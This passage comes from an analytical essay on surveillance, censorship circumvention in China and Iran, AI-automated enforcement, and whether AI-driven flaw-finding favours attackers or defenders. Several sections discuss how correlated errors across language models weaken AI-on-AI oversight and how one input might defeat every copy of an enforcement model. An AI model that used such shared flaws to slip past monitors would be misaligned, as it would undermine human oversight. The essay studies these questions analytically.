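Stored records do less to stop a message from having its effect. If a slogan only needs to get past the filter for one afternoon to bring out a crowd, it can succeed even if a later model identifies its author. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also point out that a person who disguises their face in front of a camera has the advantage of acting after the model is in place. But if the police keep the footage, the disguise has to fool later models too. A storage limit, such as the 180 days announced in Hong Kong, reduces the number of later models that can examine the footage,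 provided that the police obey the limit.

### A firewall on the researchers' own computers

People can search much more safely if they have a copy of the defence. In September 2025 more than 100,000 internal documents from Geedge Networks became public, along with the source code of its products. Fang Binxing, known as the father of China's national internet filter, the Great Firewall, founded the company in 2018. InterSecLab, one of the groups that examined the leak, found that Geedge had contracts with the governments of Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan, Myanmar and one other country it could not identify.

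In *Technical Analysis of the Geedge Networks Firewall Source Code Leak*, Ablove, Walker and colleagues (2026) built and ran Geedge's main firewall on their own machines. They could test it as often as they liked and see exactly how it responded, without risking arrest. They could also publish what they learned, so they had every advantage that KataGo's attackers had. Under Kerckhoffs's rule, designers should expect their designs to leak.

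According to Risky Bulletin's *Academics find source code overlaps between Geedge and China's Great Firewall*, the researchers found peculiarities in Geedge's code that match one of the Great Firewall's three known systems for giving false answers when a computer looks up a website's address. They found that the product's complexity makes it harder to get round but also harder to maintain. In one case, updating a database caused a core component to restart.

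Researchers who test from outside can find a blocked website only if they think to try its name. The leak also gives them a way to check their results. In *Geedge Cases*, Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues (2026) extracted 6.9 million website names from the leak and compared them with the two lists that censorship researchers use most.

A leaked copy goes out of date, however. It lacks any rules that operators have added since the leak, and Geedge can rewrite the parts that researchers have exposed. A method that works on the copy may therefore fail on the live system, like the viruses that had adapted to frozen bacteria. The leak helps most with flaws that are hard to remove, such as those in the program's basic structure.

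Regimes pool what they learn too. InterSecLab describes Chinese companies learning from their foreign installations, and Global Voices reports that Geedge shared data about its clients' internet users with students at a Chinese Academy of Sciences laboratory. The Jamestown Foundation's *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road* explains that updates can carry features from China to customers abroad.

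The probe-and-capture example shows roughly how much this helps the regimes. If five regimes each learned only from their own captures, at 1 per cent per capture, the chance that anyone in the five countries would ever find a flaw could reach about 92 per cent. If every capture improved the defences of all five, that chance would stay below 39 per cent. But when all five run the same product, a flaw found in one country may work in the others until the company fixes it.

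The company's partners do not seem to think they have won. Minutes of a July 2024 meeting in Xinjiang's capital described the effort to stop people from bypassing the firewall as a "long-term struggle and technical confrontation", according to The Globe and Mail's *Leaked files show a Chinese company is exporting the Great Firewall's censorship* (2025).

### Buying a method that works

Most people who get past the Great Firewall probably never search for a flaw, because they can pay someone who has found a way through. In China such services are called "airports", possibly after the paper aeroplane in the logo of a popular tool. The name also works as a code word on WeChat, which often filters terms such as "VPN". Blocking "airport" would presumably disrupt ordinary conversations about air travel.

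*Understanding the "Airport" Censorship Circumvention Ecosystem in China* (Habib, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,667 people who regularly get round the firewall. Fifty-five per cent used the circumvention services known as airports, and those who used nothing else paid a median of $2.80 a month. The study found 3,431 active sales sites, which people familiar with the market think belong to several hundred operators. In its tests from Beijing, only three of eight well-known alternatives worked. The eight included large international VPN services.

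This market supplies much of what a lone searcher lacks, because hundreds of operators make the attempts and quickly find out when a server stops working. They advertise on Telegram channels, the largest of which had more than 82,000 members. The authorities regularly block airports or shut them down, but customers can switch to another, and some keep two subscriptions for that reason. Habib and colleagues attribute this resilience to the number of independent operators and to free software that makes an airport easy to set up, since the technology itself is neither sophisticated nor hidden.

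About 95 per cent of the sales sites run on one of two free packages, so one programming error could expose the customers of hundreds of airports. Customer data has already leaked several times. Most airports also take payment through Alipay or WeChat Pay, which can identify the buyer. The police could use these records years later, even if the customer has no trouble today.

The survey can't show how dangerous it is to get round censorship. Habib and colleagues recruited people through online communities devoted to doing so, so they are unlikely to have reached anyone in prison or anyone who had given up. Many more respondents complained of instability than of fear of the authorities, which 47 people mentioned.

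The low level of worry may also reflect what people buy airports for. The researchers think a leading use is daily access to popular services such as Netflix and ChatGPT, and the authorities may care less about that than about access to banned political content. Many operators seem to make the same distinction. Of 15 airports the researchers tested, 13 blocked some websites themselves. Twelve blocked sites connected with Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China has banned, and nine blocked news sites. Habib and colleagues suspect that some operators do this out of conviction and others to avoid attention. The market is therefore good evidence that ordinary people can cheaply copy a method that works, but much weaker evidence that a dissident can do so safely.

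## Whether evading detection weakens the regime

Someone can bypass China's Great Firewall every day for years without threatening the regime. To threaten it, people usually have to act together. The regime will then stop them if it notices the challenge, has enough force in the right place, and can count on that force to obey. A flaw in a filter or a camera directly affects only whether the regime notices.

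### Plots and crowds

Suppose a regime has a 90 per cent chance of noticing a plot, the same chance of having enough force nearby, and the same chance that its forces obey. It then stops about 73 per cent of plots. If the plotters find a flaw that halves their chance of being noticed, the regime stops only about 36 per cent.

A mass protest works only if people see it. Once a crowd fills a square, the regime knows about it whatever its filters missed, and on the same figures has an 81 per cent chance of suppressing it. Evading detection may have helped the crowd gather, but it won't protect anyone from the police.

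The three chances also affect one another. Early warning lets the police arrest organisers before a crowd forms, so they need less force. Surveillance can also help keep the enforcers obedient. Tehran's police say all operational officers now carry body cameras, according to IranWire. Such footage could show a commander which officers held back.

### Blank paper in China

On 24 November 2022, a fire in a locked-down apartment building in Urumqi, Xinjiang, killed at least ten people. Students across China held vigils. At a university in Nanjing, after someone removed posters commemorating the victims, a student stood in silence holding a blank sheet of paper. A man snatched it from her, but she kept her arms raised as if she were still holding it. A video of this spread, and that weekend people, many holding blank sheets, protested in at least 39 cities, according to Thornton's *The A4 Movement*.

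Censors had been closing gaps for weeks. In October a lone protester hung banners on a Beijing bridge, and people shared the slogans through AirDrop, which sends files directly between nearby iPhones. The city's police then made copy shops record their customers' real names, and an iPhone update made the setting that accepts files from anyone switch off after ten minutes. In November censors deleted a popular post that asked the health authorities ten questions. They also blocked the phrase "the eleventh question", which readers had used to predict the deletion. These fixes were quick and intelligent, but none would have stopped a person from holding up a blank sheet.

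The protesters got some of what they wanted when the government reversed its Covid policy in December. But the government had already relaxed the rules slightly on 11 November, though many local officials kept the old restrictions because Beijing had punished thousands of their colleagues over outbreaks. The founder of Foxconn, which assembles iPhones, had also reportedly warned Beijing that the lockdowns endangered China's position as the world's factory. Thornton concludes that the protests affected the timing of the reversal but were not its main cause. Human Rights Watch's *The Legacy of the White Paper Protests* (2025) likewise describes them as speeding up a change that had begun. Some protesters had also called for an end to Communist Party rule, which did not happen.

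Getting past the filters also didn't protect the people who took part. Deccan Herald's *How China's police used phones and faces to track protesters* describes a man named Zhang who wore a balaclava and goggles to a Beijing protest, hid in bushes to change his jacket, and lost the plainclothes officers who seemed to be following him. The police called him the next day because his phone had been in the area. Twenty minutes later three officers were at his door, although he hadn't told them where he lived. They questioned him harshly, warned him not to protest again and left. Zhang said he was terrified and expected it would be very difficult to mobilise people again.

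Phone records of this kind can be wrong, but the researcher Lokman Tsui told DW's *China fights lockdown protests by targeting smartphones* that this hardly matters if the aim is to intimidate people rather than convict them in court. The calibration dilemma is therefore less severe for a regime that follows up a match with a warning. A passer-by who gets a frightening phone call by mistake may well be angry but is unlikely to join the next protest.

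Richardson (2025) reports in *China's 'White Paper' Protests* that more than 100 people are known to have been arrested, and that three years later nobody outside the government knew the full number or what had happened to many of them. According to Human Rights Watch, most of those arrested were soon released. The courts punished a few harshly. Kamile Wayit, a Uyghur student, was sentenced to three years in prison for sharing a video of the protests, and the filmmaker Chen Pinlin was sentenced to three and a half years for making a documentary about them.

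A later protester, Qi Hong, avoided capture by leaving China before he projected slogans against the Communist Party onto a building in Chengdu in August 2025. The police questioned his elderly mother.

### Killing in Iran

After the protests of 2022, Iran's rulers installed street cameras that used AI to detect women who broke the dress code. Women kept defying the code, as Anastasopoulos and Lian point out, and the cameras did not prevent the uprising that followed.

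That uprising began on 28 December 2025 over the collapse of the currency. It reached all 31 provinces, according to the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission* (2026), and soon turned against the government itself. On the evening of 8 January the authorities cut off the internet, mobile phones and landlines. Code words can't get past a shutdown like this, because it blocks messages regardless of what they say. It is also very expensive. Some small and medium-sized businesses lost 80 or 90 per cent of their income, according to a UN report summarised in HRANA's *UN Special Rapporteur* (2026). A few people still got videos out through Starlink, a satellite service, although parliament had made its unlicensed use a crime the previous October. Anyone judged to be an enemy agent could be sentenced to death for it.

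On 9 January Iran's National Security Council reportedly ordered the security forces to crack down "without any restraint". Witnesses told the UN mission that they saw security forces fire into crowds with shotguns, rifles and heavy machine guns. Amnesty International's *Iran* (2026) says the security forces killed thousands of people in two days. By 11 to 13 January the protests were much smaller, according to *IRN Country Bulletin Protests of December 2025 to January 2026*.

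Nobody knows how many people died. *Why Iran's clerical regime still holds as protests rage*, a Reuters analysis of 13 January (Nakhoul, 2026), quotes an Iranian official's figure of about 2,000 deaths, and the government later gave a figure of 3,117. HRANA, a human rights group based in the United States, had confirmed 7,015 deaths by 15 February, including 214 members of the security forces, and was reviewing another 11,744, which would bring the total to 18,759 if all were confirmed. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the toll may have exceeded 30,000. Mai Sato, the UN Special Rapporteur on Iran, said that some civil society estimates run into the tens of thousands, but that nobody can verify the figures because of the shutdown (Iran International, 2026).

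Detection became useful to the regime again once the streets were empty. Security forces took patient lists from hospitals, and many injured protesters stayed away from doctors for fear of arrest. By mid-February, one human rights organisation estimated that the authorities had arrested more than 50,000 people. According to Amnesty International, the authorities had executed at least 26 people in connection with the protests by the middle of the year. Reuters' *Iran's wartime hunt for protesters at home and abroad* (2026), based on interviews with more than 75 people, including human rights experts and lawyers, describes the fiercest repression in decades. Many Iranians told Reuters that fear was keeping people off the streets.

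The regime has even survived the loss of its leader. American and Israeli air strikes killed Ali Khamenei on 28 February, and his son Mojtaba succeeded him a week later (Hafezi and McDowall, 2026, *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability*). By December Mojtaba was consolidating power, according to *Tehran Games* (Azizi, 2026).

### What the two cases can prove

Anastasopoulos and Lian conclude from Iran that the regime survived through extreme violence, not technology. They are right that surveillance failed to prevent the protests in either country. But all of these facts are compatible with the view that dominant regimes win. Iran's rulers kept power even though their cameras had failed, so finding flaws in the cameras would not have been enough to remove them.

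We also can't estimate how often surveillance succeeds from these two famous failures, because both are protests that took place. If surveillance stopped ten others at the planning stage, there would be no crowds to count and probably no news reports. The finding that Chinese face recognition purchases reduced later unrest suggests that some protests were prevented this way.

They are better evidence about obedience. Iran's Revolutionary Guards and the Basij, a paramilitary force attached to them, together number close to a million. The political scientist Vali Nasr told Nakhoul that for the protests to succeed, crowds would have to stay in the streets for much longer and parts of the state, especially the security forces, would have to defect. *Tehran regime fears defections as Iran's nationwide movement defies containment* (2026), published in the Long War Journal of FDD, a Washington think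 tank, suggested that the authorities were worried about such defections. Few people defected, and *Is Iran at a Tipping Point?*, from the British defence institute RUSI, found few credible signs of high-level defections.

### Soldiers who refuse

Soldiers' refusal to obey orders has ended regimes. In early 1917 Tsar Nicholas II's government knew from months of secret police reports that anger was growing in Petrograd, then Russia's capital, and it had a huge garrison in the city. On 11 March soldiers obeyed orders to fire on crowds and killed dozens of people. The next morning men of the Volinsky regiment, some of whom had done the shooting, mutinied and went to neighbouring barracks to bring out other units. Tens of thousands of soldiers had joined them by nightfall. The tsar abdicated on 15 March.

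*Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, compares 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. The mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and the violent ones 26 per cent. Nonviolent campaigns did much better when members of the security forces defected. This may be partly because soldiers have more reason to change sides when a regime already looks finished, but a mutiny can also come first, as it did in Petrograd.

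Success has since become rarer. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth reported that fewer than 34 per cent of nonviolent campaigns and only 8 per cent of violent ones had succeeded since 2010. Digital surveillance may have contributed, but Chenoweth also points to smaller campaigns and a reliance on street demonstrations instead of strikes. Rulers have been learning from others who narrowly survived such campaigns.

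Rulers also have older ways of preventing refusal. Good Authority's *Why Iran's conscript army didn't side with protesters* (2026) describes research on more than 36,000 days of protest events worldwide between 1997 and 2015. The researchers found no difference between conscript and volunteer armies in the use of violence against protesters, though many people expect conscripts to be reluctant to shoot their neighbours. One reason for this finding is that governments can send other forces instead of conscripts. Iran has a conscript army, but it also has the Guards and the Basij, whose members it selects and trains for loyalty, and it reportedly brought in militiamen from Iraq who had no ties to the protesters.

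### How many people a ruler needs

Automation could take this much further. As Forethought points out, people who work for a ruler always have other desires, such as survival and status, but loyal AI systems might not. The dominance argument assumes machines that can do every job, but people's refusal to cooperate would lose most of its effect long before machines could do that.

Suppose a ruler has a million soldiers and police and needs 200,000 of them to put down a national uprising. The ruler falls if more than 80 per cent refuse. If machines take over 190,000 of those jobs, 10,000 obedient people are enough, and the ruler can survive even if 99 per cent refuse. A ruler who can choose those 10,000 will pick people who are likely to obey.

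The same applies to civilians. A clerk can lose a file or warn a neighbour about a raid, and workers can stop the economy. The Iranian protests began with strikes by shopkeepers and bazaar merchants. A state that no longer needed clerks and drew its income from automated industry could ignore much of this resistance.

None of this automation had happened in Iran by January 2026, and human beings did the shooting. Iran's rulers found enough willing people to kill thousands in two days, which suggests that automation would mainly help rulers whose soldiers would refuse to shoot.

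### One model in every machine

In exchange, the ruler takes on the new risk that all copies of an AI model will fail together. An input that makes one copy stand down, or mistake a protest for a parade, will probably do the same to the rest. Refusals can spread among soldiers too, as they did in Petrograd when mutineers went from barracks to barracks, but the mutineers had to persuade other men, who could say no.

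Buying models from different companies may help less than it seems to. Elliot Kim and colleagues examined more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company had more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models made highly similar errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

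An operator who runs two models side by side relies on them to disagree when something goes wrong, and gets no warning if both give the same wrong answer. Using one AI to supervise another has a related problem. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Shashwat Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled their own, and that errors were becoming more alike as models improved.

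These studies measured ordinary mistakes on test questions, which count as random disturbance here. An attacker may still need different tricks to deceive two models that misread the same question. The Go experiments are more relevant. Ordinary and transformer networks shared the ring flaw, but an opponent trained only against ordinary networks rarely beat a transformer. It is therefore still uncertain how easily one attack would defeat several well-made enforcement systems.

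Dissidents might not be the ones to find a shared flaw. They can test a filter by posting a message, but they can't safely test an armed drone by walking towards it. A foreign intelligence service, or an officer planning a coup, would have much better opportunities. A shared flaw might therefore bring down a regime without moving dissidents any closer to power.

The timing of a fault also matters, because machines that fail may work again after a repair, whereas soldiers who mutiny bring their weapons with them and can't easily go back. A fault that lasted an hour on a quiet night would achieve little. In Iran, though, the worst of the killing took two days, and the crowds had shrunk within a few more. If machines had done the shooting, a fault that disabled them for those two days might have decided the outcome.

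### Different models and human checks

A cautious ruler can respond by using models with several unrelated designs, though testing each design and proving it loyal takes extra work. If the best models tend to make the same mistakes, the ruler may also have to include some weaker ones, which will make more mistakes.

The other remedy is to keep people in charge of the machines. Anastasopoulos and Lian observe that human verification creates a bottleneck, so the speed and scale that made AI attractive begin to disappear. This is a serious drawback when millions of posts need checking, but a much smaller one when the question is whether to open fire on a city, because a ruler rarely has to make that decision.

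For such decisions, the greater difficulty is that human checks again give people a chance to refuse. Suppose ten officers supervise the machines, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of being unwilling to see them used against a crowd. If any one officer can halt the machines, there is a 40 per cent chance that somebody will. If six of the ten must agree to halt them, the chance falls to about three in a million. The ruler will prefer the second rule. But when the machines do fail, six people will then have to recognise the fault and say so in time, and each may fear that the others will report the objection as disloyalty.

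## Whether stronger AI favours finding flaws or closing them

A ruler who relies on machines will want to use AI to find the machines' faults before anyone else does, but opponents can use AI to look for the same faults. If AI improves equally for both, it isn't obvious who gains.

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that growing investment by both sides can favour the attacker at first and the defender later. For example, a wall along half of a country's border is worth little because an invader will go round it. If both countries double their spending, the wall covers the whole border and becomes worth far more than twice as much. They apply the same reasoning to software, where each side puts its effort into searching for flaws.

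### Fifty flaws

Suppose a system has 50 flaws. The attacker finds each one with probability a, and the defender finds and fixes each one first with probability d, all independently. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the attacker finds it and the defender has not already fixed it, which has probability a(1 − d). The chance that the attacker holds at least one open flaw is therefore

1 − (1 − a(1 − d))^50.

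Suppose AI improves both sides equally, so that a = d. When each side finds 1 per cent of the flaws, the attacker has about a 39 per cent chance of finding at least one that is still open. When each finds 50 per cent, the chance is nearly 100 per cent. At 99 per cent, it falls back to about 39 per cent, because the defender has already fixed almost all the flaws the attacker finds. At 99.9 per cent, it is about 5 per cent.

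Garfinkel and Dafoe calculate the average number of open flaws the attacker holds. With 50 flaws, this is 50a(1 − d), where a and d are the shares that the attacker and defender find. If both sides find the same share, the number peaks at 12.5 when each finds half, then falls towards zero as they find more. But an attacker often needs only one flaw, so the defender gains an advantage only when both sides find nearly all of them. Even when both find 90 per cent, the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of holding at least one open flaw.

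### When both sides find the same flaws

The calculation assumes that the flaws one side finds are unrelated to those the other side finds. Suppose instead that each side has a 99 per cent chance of finding each of 25 easy flaws and a 1 per cent chance of finding each of 25 hard ones. Both sides still find half the flaws on average, but the attacker's chance of finding at least one that the defender hasn't fixed falls from nearly 100 per cent to 39 per cent. This is because the defender has fixed nearly all the easy flaws and the attacker finds hardly any of the hard ones.

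When people searched for flaws, attackers and defenders seem to have found mostly different ones. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that the flaws found by each side's AI tools might overlap more, which would favour the defender.

A discovery in 2026 supports them. On 11 August a researcher at the security company Calif reported a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language used by about 70 per cent of websites. The flaw could let an outsider take over a server. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying fault that day, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). The fault had been there for more than a decade.

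Overlap in the flaws that different teams find helps the defender only once those flaws are fixed. Until then it is dangerous, because if two friendly teams can find the same flaw on the same day, a hostile team may find it too.

### A head start for defenders

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking to release to everyone. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, with up to $100 million in usage credits, it gave selected organisations access to the model so that they could secure their own software. In the notation above, Anthropic was trying to raise d before a.

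Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence and separates finding a flaw from working out how to exploit it. Epoch combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure exploitation, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. The gain in finding flaws was less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262 per cent above the 2025 baseline. But spending on searching for flaws had also risen sharply, and earlier models might have found many of the same ones for the same money.

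A defender can often fix a flaw without knowing how to exploit it, so better exploitation mainly helps attackers. But a working exploit also helps defenders by proving that a reported flaw is real, which saves the people who check reports a great deal of time. PHP's security team confirmed 15 flaws between July and October 2026, but also had to check more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. A person still reads every report and tries to reproduce it, as Daubois (2026) explains in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*.

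Some software may already be close to the stage at which defence wins. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had searched it with several AI tools before they tried Mythos Preview, which found one minor flaw and reported four others that weren't real. An attacker with a similar model would presumably also have found little, although a tool that searched differently might find flaws that all of these missed.

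PHP is evidently not at that stage. The Foundation had scanned PHP with Mythos earlier in the year, but it attributes the alarm to the reports that arrived in August. Four weeks after the emergency fix, PHP's developers had to repair seven more critical flaws, according to *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026). One of them existed because the emergency fix was incomplete.

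### Seventy-one days

PHP's developers had seen the first signs of the fault in 2024, during an outside audit. They worked out several repairs, but each had a drawback, such as breaking existing websites or requiring changes to many add-ons. Nobody knew how to exploit the fault, and the security team, which decided by consensus, could not agree on a repair. Work stalled and restarted for months, a delay the Foundation calls a "structural failure".

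After Calif's report, the repair became the Foundation's top priority, with people eventually working on it around the clock. It still took 71 days.

The model with 50 flaws leaves out such delays. Suppose a defender learns of all 50 flaws today, and attackers have a 0.1 per cent chance per day of finding each one. If the repairs take 71 days, the attackers have a 97 per cent chance of finding at least one flaw before the defender closes it. If the repairs take a week, the chance is 30 per cent, and if they take a day, it is 5 per cent. When repairs are slow, a defender whose AI finds every flaw immediately can still lose to an attacker whose AI is much worse at finding them.

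The PHP developers kept the secret for most of the 71 days while they sent the fix to the largest web hosts. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that rumours then spread on social media, Calif published a revealing video by mistake, and one company released the fix early, so attackers could study it while most users were still waiting for it. The developers brought the release forward by a day, to 21 October. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) reports that Amazon later traced one attempted attack to 17 October.

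Publishing a fix protects the people who install it but also helps attackers find the flaw, which makes everyone else less safe. Greig cites a count of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, of which at least 758,000 used versions too old to receive the fix. The security group Cisco Talos estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never receive it.

The expected wave of attacks had not come by 30 October. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, credits this partly to the advance warning to web hosts and partly to luck, since the flaws were hard to exploit. By 19 November, Slashdot's *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (2026) was describing them as widely exploited. In December, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was still asking whether the episode had been a real emergency or an overreaction. The episode is therefore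 better evidence of how slowly fixes spread than of how much damage AI-assisted attackers can do.

### Patching in a hurry

Defenders can respond by installing fixes faster, but a hurried fix can break the system it is meant to protect. In November 2026 a series of failures hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US aviation regulator and the National Security Agency. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, Associated Press, 2026) reports that the problems seemed to come from routine updates, security fixes and other malfunctions. The US government said that nothing suggested the outages were linked or that attackers had caused them. But the reporters point out that organisations are racing to fix flaws that AI has uncovered, and that this haste can cause failures.

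Adaptive attackers can make a system less robust to accidents by forcing defenders to install fixes with less testing. Suppose an untested fix has a 5 per cent chance of causing an outage, and each day of testing halves that chance. Each day of waiting also adds a 0.5 per cent chance of a break-in, which would be as harmful as an outage. The best choice is to test for three days, which leaves a 1.5 per cent risk of a break-in and a 0.6 per cent risk of an outage. If AI makes attackers ten times faster, so that the daily risk of a break-in is 5 per cent, the best choice is to install the fix at once and accept a 5 per cent risk of an outage. Outages are then about eight times as likely as before, even if no attack occurs.

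Some governments and companies around the world avoided the choice by taking their websites offline on 21 October, as Scribner (2026) reports in *Black October*. A regime could take a ministry's website offline for a day, but if it switched off its censorship filter, it would have to block all messages or let them all through.

Fixes and other updates also add new code, which has its own flaws. Suppose a system gains five flaws a month and both sides find 99 per cent of them. From these new flaws alone, the attacker has a 45 per cent chance of knowing about an unfixed one at some point during the year. Garfinkel and Dafoe accept that defence wins in the long run only if defenders can find most flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones. AI that writes code quickly but carelessly would delay the point at which defenders can do so.

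### Proving that a flaw is absent

Defenders could also prove that a program has no flaws of a certain kind, instead of hunting for them one at a time. They write a *specification*, an exact mathematical statement of what the program must and must not do, and then a proof that the program meets it for every possible input. A small checking program verifies each step of the proof. A routine that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, too many to test, and an opponent may need only one that exposes a flaw.

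The difficulty has been the amount of work these proofs take. In 2009 researchers in Australia completed such a proof for seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of code, and it took about 20 person-years. At that rate, a million lines would take about 2,300 person-years. AI that could write the proofs might make this practical, and nobody would have to trust the AI, because the checker would reject a faulty proof.

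A proof can remove a whole class of flaws at once, such as memory-handling errors, which caused both of the October flaws in PHP. Proofs help most when the defender is already very good at finding the remaining flaws. Suppose that 35 of 50 flaws are memory errors and a proof eliminates them all. If both sides find half of the other 15, the attacker still has a 99 per cent chance of knowing of a flaw the defender hasn't fixed. If both sides find 99 per cent of flaws, the proof lowers that chance from 39 per cent to 14 per cent.

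A proof also shows only that a system meets its specification, which may itself be flawed. The bank whose cash machines accepted any customer's PIN with any account number could have proved that the machines worked exactly as specified, and the thief would still have got the money. A proof cannot stop an official from selling a password or a technician from installing the wrong version.

Learned classifiers are even harder to verify, because nobody can write an exact specification of veiled criticism or suspicious behaviour. That is why censors train a model on examples instead of writing rules. Researchers can sometimes prove that no change below a certain size will alter a classifier's answer for a particular picture. But they can't prove that the answer is right, and people who want to disguise something can make larger changes. A regime could have a firewall that provably never crashes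 but still misclassifies what passes through it.

### Flaws that nobody can fix

Retraining a classifier on known attacks usually leaves other attacks that work, as the Go experiments showed. Suppose that one of the 50 flaws has no fix. The attacker's chance of holding an open flaw is then at least a, the chance of finding that one flaw, however good the defender is. If both sides find 99.9 per cent of the flaws, the attacker's chance is 99.9 per cent, compared with 5 per cent when every flaw can be fixed. The defender therefore loses the advantage it had when both sides were highly capable, and stronger AI on both sides favours the attacker at every level of capability.

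Garfinkel and Dafoe found a similar exception in missile defence. If each interceptor has a 90 per cent chance of stopping its missile, about one missile gets through when ten interceptors meet ten missiles, and about ten get through when a hundred meet a hundred. More spending on both sides always helps the attacker, because the defender can't realistically deploy enough interceptors to block every path.

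A message filter is more like missile defence than like software repair. Suppose it catches 90 per cent of disguised posts. If AI lets people write ten times as many, and lets the censor check them all, ten times as many will get through. Checking every post with two language models would help less than it might seem to, because the models often make the same errors.

If both sides make equal progress in AI, some material will probably still get past censors. But the ordinary software that runs the cameras, databases and machines might eventually become secure enough that no attack gets through.

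### Who has the AI

The two sides are unlikely to have equally strong AI. A regime can buy more chips, control who else buys them, and keep its strongest models to itself. The table shows how such an advantage changes the outcome in the model with 50 flaws. Each entry is the attacker's chance of holding at least one open flaw.

| | Attacker finds 1% | Attacker finds 50% | Attacker finds 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
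| Defender fixes 50% first | 22% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Defender fixes 99% first | 0.5% | 22% | 39% |
| Defender fixes 99.9% first | 0.05% | 2.5% | 5% |

A regime that is slow to fix its systems depends on keeping AI away from its opponents. In the top row, an attacker who goes from finding 1 per cent of the flaws to finding half becomes almost certain to succeed. Well-equipped opponents are much less of a threat to a regime that has fixed nearly everything.

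It will be hard to keep opponents at 1 per cent. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the strongest models by months. Epoch cites a claim by the startup AISLE that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities. This suggests that attackers would still have useful models if the best one were withheld. It doesn't show that small models are nearly as good, because recognising a flaw is probably easier than finding it in a large program without a hint.

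A lead is also temporary. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend in April 2026, models on the trend would have matched it by about November. Epoch's range of 3 to 13 months puts that date between July 2026 and May 2027. During the lead, a defender using the model can find flaws before others can, but this helps only if the defender also fixes them before the lead ends. PHP's repair took 71 days after Calif's report, which is within seven months, but the two years since the first signs are well outside it, and some systems are never updated.

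A regime might be better at this than the PHP Foundation, since it can order every ministry to install a fix. On the other hand, outsiders found PHP's flaws and reported them to the people who could repair them, and few will do the same for a secret police database. Keeping its code secret makes flaws harder for a regime's opponents to find, but the regime then has to find them itself.

Dissidents who can get AI may not be able to use it safely. A company that runs a model for its customers can record what they ask and hand the records to the police. Running a model on their own computers avoids this, but the more capable open models need expensive hardware, which a regime can restrict and track. People abroad can search for flaws instead and send home what they find.

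AI helps dissidents most when they have a copy of the program, such as the leaked Geedge firewall, to search for flaws. If they don't have a copy, AI may reduce the number of test messages they need by choosing them better, but it doesn't make each message less dangerous to send.

The regime can also use its AI to look for flaws in dissidents' phones and in the tools they use to get past censorship. In that case, the attacker has more chips. Dissidents have powerful help with their phones, because Apple and Google fix flaws for all their customers at once, but much less help with the free software behind most of China's "airports". PHP's maintainers were short of money and staff even though most of the web depended on their work, and the volunteers who maintain the software behind the airports may have even less of both.
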